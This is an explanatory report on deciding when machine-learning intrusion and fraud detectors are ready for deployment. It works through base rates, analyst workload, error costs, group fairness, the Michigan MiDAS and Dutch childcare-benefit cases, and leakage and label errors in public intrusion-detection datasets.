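# Readiness criteria for deploying machine learning in intrusion and fraud detection

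## What learned detectors do and what it means for one to be ready

Intrusion detection means watching computers and networks for signs of break-ins or misuse. Fraud detection does the same for payments, bank accounts and loan applications. For decades, organisations relied mostly on rules that experts wrote by hand. Many now add a learned detector, a model trained on past data to score events, such as network connections or payments, for signs of intrusion or fraud. A bank may let such a model refuse a payment, and a network operator may let one disconnect a machine.

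Unlike handwriting recognition programs, fraud detectors have adversaries who make a living by fooling them. This is a large part of why deciding how far to trust a detector is a separate problem from building one.

### From raw record to action

Suppose a computer in a company's accounts department connects to a server abroad at 2:10 a.m., stays connected for 50 minutes and sends out 900 megabytes (the figures in this example and the next are invented). A sensor on the network records the packets, with their addresses, sizes and timestamps. Software then converts these records into features, which are numbers that describe the connection as a whole. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) lists features in common use, including the duration and volume of a session, the gaps between packets and the frequency of particular content. The model turns the features into a score of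 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company has set its threshold at 0.90, so an alert appears on an analyst's screen. Some products, called intrusion prevention systems, also cut the connection themselves.

A fraud detector might have to score a payment of 640 euros to an online electronics shop, made with a card whose owner mostly buys groceries. The raw record holds only the amount, the shop, the time and the card number. These are weak evidence on their own, since 640 euros is routine for one customer and very unusual for another. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) explains that fraud systems therefore usually work on aggregated features, which combine many transactions to capture a customer's habits. One such feature might be the ratio of this payment to the card's average over the past month. The bank in this example approves payments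 that score below 0.60 and blocks those that score above 0.95. If this payment scores 0.71, it goes to an investigator for review because it falls between the two thresholds.

The model supplies only the score. The organisation chooses the thresholds and the actions they trigger, and it can adjust both in an afternoon without changing the model.

### Rules, anomalies and labelled examples

A signature rule is a pattern that an expert writes in advance, such as a string of bytes known from a particular piece of malware, or three payments within a minute from a country where the card has never been used. Rules catch the attacks their writers anticipated, and an analyst can see at once why one fired. They miss new attacks, and often small variations on old ones.

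Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like in a training phase and then flags whatever departs from it, so nobody has to foresee the attack. Dorothy Denning introduced the idea in 1987 with a system that kept a profile of each user's login frequency, password failures, session length and use of computing resources. The method assumes that attacks look different from normal behaviour. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password at nine on a Monday and reads files that the real employee reads may look normal, while an employee working late from a hotel looks unusual.

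A supervised classifier learns from past events labelled malicious or legitimate. It can pick up combinations of features that no expert would think to write down, and it handles variants of familiar attacks better than a fixed rule does. It is of little use against an attack unlike anything in its training data, and it needs labels, which are hard to get for intrusions. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) still describes the scarcity of labelled attacks as a persistent obstacle. An organisation can run all of these methods side by side.

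### Counting the errors

Any method's results on events with known answers fit in a small table. In this example, a detector has scored 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent (these figures are also invented).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real frauds that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that it wrongly flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that really are fraud, here 80 out of 278, or about 29%. An investigator would therefore find that about seven in ten flags are false alarms, even though the false-positive rate is only 2%, and that proportion rises as fraud becomes rarer. The same definitions apply to intrusions.

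Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here because a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%, higher than this detector's 97.8%.

Raising the threshold cuts false alarms and lets more fraud through, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Attackers can shift these numbers in their favour. In evasion, an attacker changes a malicious event until the trained detector passes it. Lunghi and colleagues describe a fraudster with many stolen cards who tries payment after payment to learn which ones the model accepts as genuine, knowing the bank will block some of the cards. In poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data or labels so that the trained model makes errors. Lunghi and colleagues consider this much harder against fraud detectors, because outsiders generally cannot reach the training set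 and would have to inject a huge number of transactions to have an effect.

### Why finding attacks is unlike other machine learning

By 2010, machine learning was already used for translation, product recommendations and spam filtering, and researchers had built intrusion detectors with nearly every technique available. Yet Sommer and Paxson found hardly any of these detectors in real-world networks. Operators instead used Snort, which matches traffic against signature rules. Sommer and Paxson argued that intrusion detection is fundamentally different from the tasks where machine learning had done well.

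A classifier works best when it has examples of every class and only has to match a new item to the class it most resembles. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspect, which Sommer and Paxson called the closed-world assumption. They allowed that it can work if the model of normal is very precise or if mistakes do little harm. Neither condition holds on a network. A bad book recommendation does a shop almost no harm, whereas each false alarm uses up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be disastrous.

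The model of normal traffic cannot be very precise because network traffic is so varied. It consists of a great many separate sessions, and their variety need not average out over a longer window. To show this, Sommer and Paxson reproduced a well-known measurement of Ethernet traffic from August 1989. The plots count packets in intervals from a hundredth of a second up to 100 seconds, and the traffic looks about equally bursty in all of them.

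A detector can correctly flag a connection as unusual, but the analyst also needs to know whether it is harmful. Suppose the detector picks out the 900 megabytes that left the accounts department at night. That could be theft or a new backup job. To tell which, somebody has to find out what the machine was doing and whether the company allows it.

Sommer and Paxson also raised the problem of finding data to train and test such a system on. Real traffic is full of private information, so operators seldom share it, and researchers fall back on a few public datasets. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) observes that many studies report near-perfect detection on these datasets, and warns that inflated evaluations create false confidence. The last problem Sommer and Paxson listed was that an adversary may be able to mislead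 the system on purpose.

Their observation about deployment is out of date, but the reasons behind it have held up better. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* cites the argument as still relevant because real traffic is imbalanced and keeps changing, while the standard tests assume balanced classes and stable conditions.

### How much of this carries over to fraud

Less than one might expect, though the parts that do carry over are awkward ones.

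The biggest difference between fraud and intrusion detection is the supply of labelled examples. Cardholders dispute payments they did not make, so a bank accumulates many confirmed frauds, even if confirmation arrives weeks late. It can then train an ordinary classifier on both fraudulent and legitimate payments. Anomalies are also easier to interpret, because the bank can call the customer and ask whether they made the payment. Card transactions have a fixed format, which removes some of the variety found in network traffic, although customers' habits still differ and change.

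Errors are still costly, but the bank can price many of them. Lunghi and colleagues cite an estimate that global losses from payment fraud rose from $9.84 billion in 2011 to $32.39 billion in 2020. No comparable record exists for intrusions, where the victim may never learn what the attacker took. A bank can compare the fraud a detector stops with the cost of investigators and annoyed customers, and estimate at least roughly whether the detector pays for itself.

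Fraud detection faces an adversary just as intrusion detection does. Public data for testing is scarce in both fields, because banks guard transaction records as closely as network operators guard traffic. Fraud labels are also less complete than they look. When a bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was genuine. Some kinds of fraud are hard to label at all, because a borrower who never meant to repay a loan looks much like one who lost a job.

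### How widely organisations use them

In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cybersecurity, which includes many uses besides detectors. The figures were 46% for intrusion and anomaly response and 40% for analysing user behaviour. SANS (2026), a security training company, surveyed people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. It found that 79% of centres use AI or machine learning tools. But only 36% of respondents had built the tools into a defined workflow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*.

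Interviews suggest lower adoption than the surveys do. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) cites two practitioner studies that report low adoption in these centres and attribute it to unreliable alarms and to models that nobody can test adequately for a high-security environment. Those studies are small, with 21 and 17 participants, and older than the surveys. The two kinds of evidence may not conflict, because a company can own a product that contains a model while its analysts still rely mainly on the rules.

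In finance, the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 58% of surveyed firms use AI for fraud detection, a figure that seems to include pilots. Counting only systems in production gives a lower number. In 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 of the euro area's largest banks, which it supervises directly, and ten of them used AI for fraud detection. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), those ten were about 26% of the large banks that reported such systems in production. That implies around 38 banks, or roughly a third of the 110 in the ECB's data for 2024.

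The true share is probably higher. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, say it is unclear whether logistic regression, a simple and very old statistical model, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. A bank that scores payments with logistic regression has a learned detector, even if it doesn't report the model as AI.

The banks in the workshops mostly rely on established methods such as gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Some use neural networks, but none had adopted generative AI for detecting fraud.

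### Readiness criteria and levels of authority

A readiness criterion is a condition, with a test and a threshold, that a detector must meet before it receives a stated level of authority. "The detector must be accurate" does not qualify. "Over four weeks of live payments, the detector must flag fewer than one in a thousand legitimate ones before it may block any" does, because someone can run the test and the detector can fail it. (The threshold here is a pass mark for the whole detector and has nothing to do with the cut-off on the score of a single event.)

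Authority comes in four levels.

| Authority level | Network connection | Card payment |
|---|---|---|
| Score silently (shadow mode) | The system logs the score and nobody acts on it | The bank logs the score and decides by its existing rules |
| Alert a person | An analyst receives the alert and investigates | An investigator receives the alert after the payment has gone through |
| Act once a person confirms | The system isolates the machine if an analyst agrees | The system freezes the card if an investigator agrees |
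| Act alone | The system cuts the connection at once | The system refuses the payment at once |

Real arrangements can be hard to assign to a level. In the earlier example, the bank sent a payment with a score of 0.71 to an investigator, which looks like the second or third level. But if the payment waits for the review, the detector has already delayed a customer with no human involved, and the bank should have authorized it to do that.

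A detector with a "human in the loop" may still act alone. All the banks in the ECB's workshops kept some human involvement in fraud detection. At some, a person made the final decision, while at others people provided oversight afterwards, for instance when a client complained. A detector that refuses payments acts alone if people review its decisions only when somebody complains.

A detector is therefore ready only for a particular role and setting. If the 10,000 payments in the table of counts are one day's business, the detector produces 278 alerts a day, which a team of fifteen investigators might handle comfortably but a team of two could not. If the same model is used to block payments at the same threshold, 198 honest customers a day have their cards refused. At a bank whose customers travel more, the 2% false-positive rate no longer applies, because the model learned what is normal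 from other people. The same concern applies to the 38% of respondents who, in Infosecurity Magazine's account of the SANS survey, use vendors' tools without customising them, because even a vendor that tested its product carefully did so on somebody else's network.

Even within one bank, a pass applies only to the version of the model that was tested. None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning after deployment, and Singh and colleagues give stability and ease of auditing as the reasons.

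Promoting a detector to a higher level also changes what attackers can learn about it. They can learn nothing from a detector in shadow mode, because every payment gets the same treatment whatever its score. Once the detector can refuse payments, a fraudster with stolen cards can learn a little more about where the threshold lies from each refusal. Four weeks of good results in shadow mode therefore come from a period when nobody could probe the model this way.

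## Set the acceptable error rates from base rates, workload and harm

A bank or network operator can work out acceptable error rates before anyone tests a detector. It needs estimates of how rare attacks are, how many alerts its staff can read, how much harm each kind of error does, and who suffers it.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Precision depends on the base rate b (the share of all events that are malicious), the recall r and the false-positive rate f. A fraction b × r of all events are attacks that the detector flags. A fraction (1 − b) × f are legitimate events that it flags by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives

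precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When the base rate b is tiny, false alarms far outnumber real ones unless the false positive rate f is tiny too. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to a hypothetical site with a few dozen computers. It assumes a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are malicious. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1 legitimate record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, about 98% are false. Recall affects precision far less. With 1 in 100,000 legitimate records flagged, cutting recall from 100% to 70% only lowers precision from 66% to 58%.

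When a condition is rare, most people overestimate the chance that a positive result is correct, which is the "fallacy" in the title of Axelsson's paper. In his example, a test is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, and someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

Two hypothetical examples, a company network and a bank, show how much the base rate matters. A flow record summarizes one network connection.

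| | Network | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Events a day | 10,000,000 flow records | 1,000,000 payments |
| Malicious events a day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| True alerts a day | 90 | 800 |
| False alerts a day | about 10,000 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 13.8% |
| False-positive rate needed for 50% precision | 1 in 111,000 | 1 in 1,250 |

The bank's false-positive rate is five times higher than the network's, but its precision is fifteen times higher because fraud is a hundred times more common at the bank than malicious flows are on the network. On a test set where half the flows were malicious, the network's detector would have a precision of 99.9%. Precision measured on a test set is therefore not useful until it is recalculated for the real base rate.

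The base rate for intrusions is a guess, because nobody counts undetected ones. If the network has 10 malicious flows a day instead of 100, precision drops to about 0.09%.

Recall also depends on whether one counts malicious flows or intrusions. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) reconstructs an intrusion from November 2021 in which a single compromised server set off 1,069 alerts of one type. The network's 100 malicious flows might likewise belong to three intrusions, and an analyst who follows up one alert from each has found all three. Recall per intrusion is therefore the more useful figure, alongside the number of false alerts a day.

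### How many alerts people can read

*SherAgent*, a 2026 paper on a tool for investigating attacks, found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. If the network's operator has ten analysts who each spend six hours a day on alerts, at 15 minutes per alert, they can handle 240 alerts a day. The detector would send them 10,090 a day, which is work for about 420 people. If 90 of the 240 alerts are true, at most 150 can be false, so the false-positive rate must not exceed about 1 in 67,000.

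Payment alerts may be quicker to investigate. At five minutes each, twenty investigators could clear 1,440 alerts a day, but the bank's detector produces 5,795. To stay within the investigators' capacity, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 1,560 legitimate payments.

Both limits assume that the staff have no other alerts to read, which is rarely true. Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a nine-person security operations centre at an American supercomputing facility between 2018 and 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% were related to a successful attack. This was a single site with an unusually open network, and from 2020 a router handled some of the alerts automatically. But *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) reports a similar imbalance at two customers of a commercial centre, with about 30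 million alerts and 42 incidents over 390 days. (The alert count includes rules the centre had silenced, so its analysts saw fewer.) Both centres used hand-written rules. A learned detector would add its alerts to the queue those rules already produce, and could use only those of the 240 places that the queue leaves free.

Surveys suggest the same, though they are less rigorous. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a vendor-commissioned survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to manage them, who investigated 37%. At that rate, each person would investigate about 230 alerts a day, spending about two minutes on each, so either software does much of this work or "investigated" means a quick look. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which was also sponsored, calculates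 that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 analysts.

Deciding which alerts are false is also difficult. In the supercomputing data, 49% of alerts were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity was innocent. At least another 27% were failed attacks. A vendor could count all of these as correct detections. For a workload limit, it makes more sense to call an alert false if nobody needed to act on it.

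Recall has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts could not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks in the period the alerts cover. A detector that uses only those alerts could therefore catch at most seven of the 11 attacks, or 64%.

Axelsson guessed that staff would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. He relied on research from power stations and paper mills because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports such an experiment with volunteers at an American university, 51 of whom were included in the analysis. One group judged a set of alarms that were 50% false, and the other judged a set that were 86% false. The second group took about 40% longer, and the difference in how many real attacks the groups caught was not statistically significant.

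The median precision of the volunteers' own decisions also fell, from 80% to 33%, but Bayes' rule accounts for most of that drop. Someone who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second without judging any alarm differently, so the slowdown is the more interesting result. An hour in a computer lab is also very different from months of false alarms, so 50% is still more a convention than a finding.

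In the experiment, "false alarm rate" means the share of alarms that are false, whereas Axelsson uses the term for the share of legitimate events that raise an alarm. A supplier who quotes the network's operator a false alarm rate of 1% could therefore mean one false alert a day or 100,000.

Analysts can read alerts in order of risk rather than arrival. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranked alerts by simple signs of risk, such as several different rules firing on one machine within a short time. Across eight datasets, a true alert outranked a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when alerts were ranked by each rule's severity label. Even with this better ranking, many false alerts can come before a true one. One tool at one company in the study raised 15,060 alerts in a week,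 and if 8% of those outrank a true alert, analysts must read about 1,200 before reaching it. An assessor should therefore ask what share of attacks appears among the alerts the team will reach, here the top 240 a day.

The alert workload also has to be manageable on bad days. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that the most serious failures come more from sudden surges in alerts than from the usual volume. A team that can just keep up on an average day will leave half its alerts unread when the number doubles. Teams under pressure also write exceptions into their rules to silence false alarms, and an attacker might hide in any of them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that these exceptions pile up and persist.

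### What each mistake costs

Capacity limits how many alerts an organisation can handle, but the number it should aim for also depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let L be the loss from letting a fraud through and C the cost of wrongly flagging a legitimate payment. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, passing it costs p × L on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C. Flagging is cheaper when p is above C / (C + L).

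Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank 200 euros. Texting the customer to confirm a payment might cost 1 euro in annoyance, a short delay 5 euros, and a refusal 50 euros, because some customers will switch to another card. A text is then worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 0.5%, a delay above 2.4%, and a refusal above 20%. The next table applies these costs to three possible thresholds for the bank's detector. The middle threshold is the one used in the earlier table.

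| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Daily cost if a false alarm costs 1 euro | 5 euros | 50 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 81,000 | 85,000 | 130,000 |
| Middle | 80% | 0.5% | 45,000 | 65,000 | 290,000 |
| Low | 90% | 2% | 40,000 | 120,000 | 1,019,000 |

Each cost has a different best threshold, which is low for text messages, in the middle for delays and high for refusals. Without a detector, the bank would lose 200,000 euros a day to fraud. Compared with that, the middle setting saves a good deal of money when the bank delays payments, but it costs more than having no detector when the bank refuses them.

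Overall precision can be a misleading guide to choosing a threshold. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 200 more frauds but also raises 3,996 more false alarms, so fewer than 5% of the additional flags are correct, even though the middle threshold's overall precision is 13.8%. The 20% precision that a refusal requires applies to these additional flags.

Losses also vary between payments. If a false alarm costs 5 euros, a 640-euro payment is worth flagging once the probability of fraud reaches 0.8%, but a 5-euro payment only at 50%. Setting thresholds this way requires scores that behave like probabilities, so that about 2% of the payments scored 0.02 are fraudulent. Many models' raw scores don't, so someone has to check them against past cases and correct them.

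C is the hardest number to find because banks rarely publish how many legitimate payments they refuse, and many of the estimates come from companies that sell fraud detection.

L is hard to estimate for intrusions, but the operator can work backwards from the cost of investigating alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) calculates a security centre's staff costs from the number of alerts, the share that needs a person, the time per task and hourly pay. At 60 euros an hour, the network's 10,090 alerts would cost about 151,000 euros a day to investigate, or roughly 1,700 euros for each malicious flow found. Managers who cannot estimate the cost of an intrusion may still be able to judge whether that is too much to spend on finding one malicious flow.

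### When a flag becomes an accusation

The bank's calculation includes a customer's trouble only if the customer complains or closes the account. A public agency may not face even those consequences, because the people it accuses can't go elsewhere.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide fraud cases automatically. MiDAS used fixed rules rather than a learned model. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes them as "logic trees" that the agency supplied. When a claimant's record did not match the employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days (14 by post), it recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even when claimants said they had made an honest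 mistake.

Claimants then had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding too late. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could seize tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped collecting benefits in 2013 and did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account in 2014. The agency billed her $7,095 for benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

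The agency later reviewed the cases in which people had not appealed. According to MIRS News Service's *UIA to Refund $20.8M After Nearly 70% Fraud Cases Overturned* (2017), 40,195 of these were computer decisions, and the agency reversed 85% of those. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives an error rate of 92%, but that figure comes from appeals, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

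A reversal rate of 85% means a precision of about 15%, slightly better than the hypothetical bank's 13.8%. Investigators could have worked with a list on which one person in seven was guilty, but Michigan billed everyone on it.

Reversal rates were high even when people were involved. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers cases in which staff had played some part, and the agency had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed that year. The agency sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, so a person who worked in January and lost the job in February could appear to have been working while claiming. Staff who applied the same logic trees to these figures could make the same mistakes.

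The agency also had little financial reason to notice. Michigan Public (2016) reported that penalties and interest in its contingent fund had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million. In the formula, C was negative for the agency in the short run, since a false accusation could bring in money. According to a later opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the director switched off automatic fraud decisions after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people only in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

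In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, the tax authority used a learned model to score applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and it judged this discriminatory. Much of the damage, though, came from law and policy. Officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who could not account for a small part of it, and they stopped payments to all the customers of childminding agencies they suspected. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. If the tax authority had picked applications at random, different parents would have received equally large demands.

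### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

An overall false-positive rate can hide this kind of unfairness. Suppose 5% of the bank's legitimate payments come from recent immigrants, and the detector wrongly flags 4% of them because their spending looks unlike most of its training data. It can flag 0.32% of everyone else's legitimate payments and still show 0.5% overall. If the bank refuses every flagged payment and the errors are independent, an honest immigrant who makes 40 payments a month has an 80% chance of at least one refusal. For other customers the chance is 12%. (Real errors probably cluster, so that fewer people get more refusals each.)

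In 2024 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions released an internal analysis of a machine learning model that flags benefit advance requests for fraud checks. The analysis found such gaps, with statistically significant disparities between groups in how often the model wrongly flagged people.

If fraud is more common in one group than another, and the detector has the same recall and false-positive rate in both, its flags will be correct more often in the group with more fraud. The assessor therefore cannot require every error rate to be equal and has to choose which one to compare. For a detector that refuses payments, the false-positive rate seems the right choice, because it is the rate at which honest customers are turned away. The bank may first have to find out which group each customer belongs to, because banks often do not record this.

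### Limits to write down before the test

An assessor who sees the results before setting the limits can usually find a threshold at which the detector looks acceptable. The limits below are based on the invented figures above. They allow one group's error rate to be up to twice another's, which is a judgement that somebody has to make and defend.

| Limit | Network detector, alerting analysts | Bank detector, refusing payments alone |
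|---|---|---|
| What counts as a false positive | An alert on which nobody needed to act | A refused payment that the cardholder had really made |
| Base rate to assume | 10 to 100 malicious flows in 10 million | 500 to 1,000 frauds in a million payments |
| Most flags on a busy day | 240, less the alerts from other tools | As many as customer service can put right the same day |
| Highest false-positive rate | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,000 overall, and 1 in 500 for any group |
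| Lowest precision | 37% at the higher base rate | 20% among the least suspicious payments refused |
| Lowest recall | More intrusions than the existing rules catch with the same number of alerts | More fraud, in euros, than the existing rules stop with the same number of refusals |
| Worst result of one error | 15 wasted minutes | One refused payment, with a way to reach a person at once |

The network's detector has a false-positive rate 67 times its limit, and no plausible amount of hiring would make up the difference. The bank's detector has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which is five times the limit for refusing payments, but the bank could reasonably use it to send text messages. A bank may also face legal limits on its fraud rate, which would raise the recall it needs. Either organisation can test whether its detector meets the recall limit only if people also check a random sample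 of the events the detector did not flag.

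## Check that the reported detection rates are real

A detector can meet all those limits in an honest developer's test and still miss most attacks on the buyer's network. A common cause is data leakage, where information about the test cases reaches the model during training and inflates its measured performance.

### One attack, thousands of near-identical records

Suppose an attacker's tool tries 5,000 passwords on a server and opens a new connection for each guess. The 5,000 flow records look almost the same, because the tool sends about the same number of bytes each time and the server refuses in the same way. As is common, a developer shuffles all the records in the dataset, trains a model on 70% and tests it on the rest. About 3,500 of the guesses land in the training set and 1,500 in the test set. The model can flag all 1,500 just because they closely match records it was trained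 on. It may still miss a second attacker whose tool waits ten seconds between guesses.

The remedy is to put all records from the same attack into the same set, either training or test. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) measured the difference on 3.6 million flow records from a test network of smart devices. One of their models detected 80% of attack flows when they kept each recording session whole and 94% when they shuffled the flows. Shuffling also raised false alarms, so leakage does not make every measure look better.

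### Holding out whole attacks

João Campos of the University of Coimbra tested how much published results depend on such shuffling. His *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses four public datasets of flow records. UNSW-NB15 has 2.5 million records, CIC-IDS2017 has 2.8 million and CIC-IDS2018 has 16 million. Researchers generated much of this traffic by simulating users and attacks. The fourth dataset, CNS-IDS2017, is a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017.

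Campos first shuffled the records in two of the datasets, which is common practice, and got near-perfect scores, as earlier studies had. He then trained each model on all attack campaigns but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every campaign. The datasets do not mark which records belong to which campaign, so in some cases he held out a whole day instead.

He reports many of the results as F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

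F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 0.18. For each kind of test, the table gives the best F1 for telling attacks from legitimate traffic.

| Training data | Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Same dataset, shuffled (70% for training, 30% for the test) | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
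| CIC-IDS2017 | Same dataset, held-out campaigns or days | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| CNS-IDS2017 (corrected) | Same dataset, held-out campaigns or days | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | Same dataset, held-out campaigns or days | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | CIC-IDS2018 | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 |

On CIC-IDS2017, a model that appeared to detect nearly all attack flows detected less than half of them when tested on new campaigns. Errors in the original data, and not just leakage, account for much of the drop, since F1 recovered to 0.949 when the data was corrected and the campaigns were still held out. Shuffling hides such errors because a model trained on part of a mislabelled attack can learn the wrong labels and score well by repeating them.

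The 0.949 is also less impressive than it looks. It is the score of the best of eight versions that Campos tried, chosen after the results were in. About a quarter of the records in the corrected dataset are also attacks, which keeps precision high. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. On the example network, which has 10 million flows a day, that would mean about 30,000 false alerts daily, 200 times what the analysts could handle.

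Models that also had to name the type of attack did much worse. On UNSW-NB15, one model's balanced accuracy (its average recall over all classes, including legitimate traffic) was 99.3% when it only had to separate attacks from legitimate traffic, and 38.2% when it had to name the attacks. Many of its naming mistakes confused one attack with another, which would still raise an alert. The failures were more serious on CIC-IDS2017, where the model recognised none of the infiltration records and 0.5% of the password guessing. On the corrected data it recognised most of the infiltration but still did poorly on two kinds of web attack, for which the dataset has only 18 and 13 records. Training a separate model for each type of attack helped. On CIC-IDS2018, this raised recall for distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood a server with traffic, from 0.2% to 68.4%, though about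 half of the new model's flags were wrong.

The last two rows of the table show transfer between datasets with largely the same attack tools but different networks. A model trained on the 2017 data did slightly better on the 2018 data (0.776) than a model trained on the 2018 data itself (0.767). The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the transfer tests used only the features and attack types that both datasets share. Still, detecting attacks on a new day in the same laboratory may be about as hard for a model as detecting them in a new laboratory.

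Some limits of the design make the held-out scores look worse than they should. Some types of attack appear on only one day, so Campos merged similar ones, such as five denial-of-service tools into one class and password guessing against two different services into another. A held-out day can therefore contain a tool the model has never seen, which is harder to detect than a new attack with a familiar tool. The held-out tests also used differently built models from the shuffled tests, with shallower decision trees and less legitimate traffic in training. All four datasets are old and partly artificial, so 0.949 and 0.596 are not forecasts for a real network, but they do show that 0.997 was not a reliable measure of detection.

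### Errors in the test data

The best-documented faults are in CIC-IDS2017. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the original traffic and the software that turned it into flow records. The software closed a record as soon as one side of a connection signalled that it had finished sending. The last few packets then became a second record with the same label as the first. These extra records make up 25.9% of the dataset.

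The dataset's creators had also labelled traffic by address and time, without looking at its content, so a connection from the attacker's machine during the attack counted as malicious even if the attacker sent no data. One denial-of-service tool was supposed to hold connections open but sent requests to close them. Reprocessing the data cannot fix that, because the attack itself was faulty.

Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, found further errors in the 2017 and 2018 datasets and released the corrected data that Campos used. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes more flaws in the labels and the packet capture. A vendor that quotes results on the original CIC-IDS2017 is using data whose faults have been public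 for about five years.

### When the model learns the laboratory

A model may also learn an artefact, a pattern that comes from how the data was produced rather than from attacks.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants a script in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers. A defender would normally look for suspicious text in the web request. Flow records contain no text, only quantities such as sizes and timings, yet a model in Campos's tests had surprisingly high recall for these attacks on CIC-IDS2018. The dataset has 230 records of cross-site scripting, from two experiments. Campos suspects that the model learned something about how the laboratory simulated the attacks, such as the gaps between packets. If he is right, the model would probably miss the same attack when it is carried out with other tools.

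Roy and Minu found two obvious artefacts in their dataset. In six of its seven attack categories, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine, and the dataset's makers recorded each category in a separate period. A model given timestamps could therefore learn when the attacks took place. Adding timestamps raised one model's recall for ARP spoofing, a way of intercepting traffic on a local network, from 36% to 99.5%. Once deployed, the model could not use those learned times to detect new attacks.

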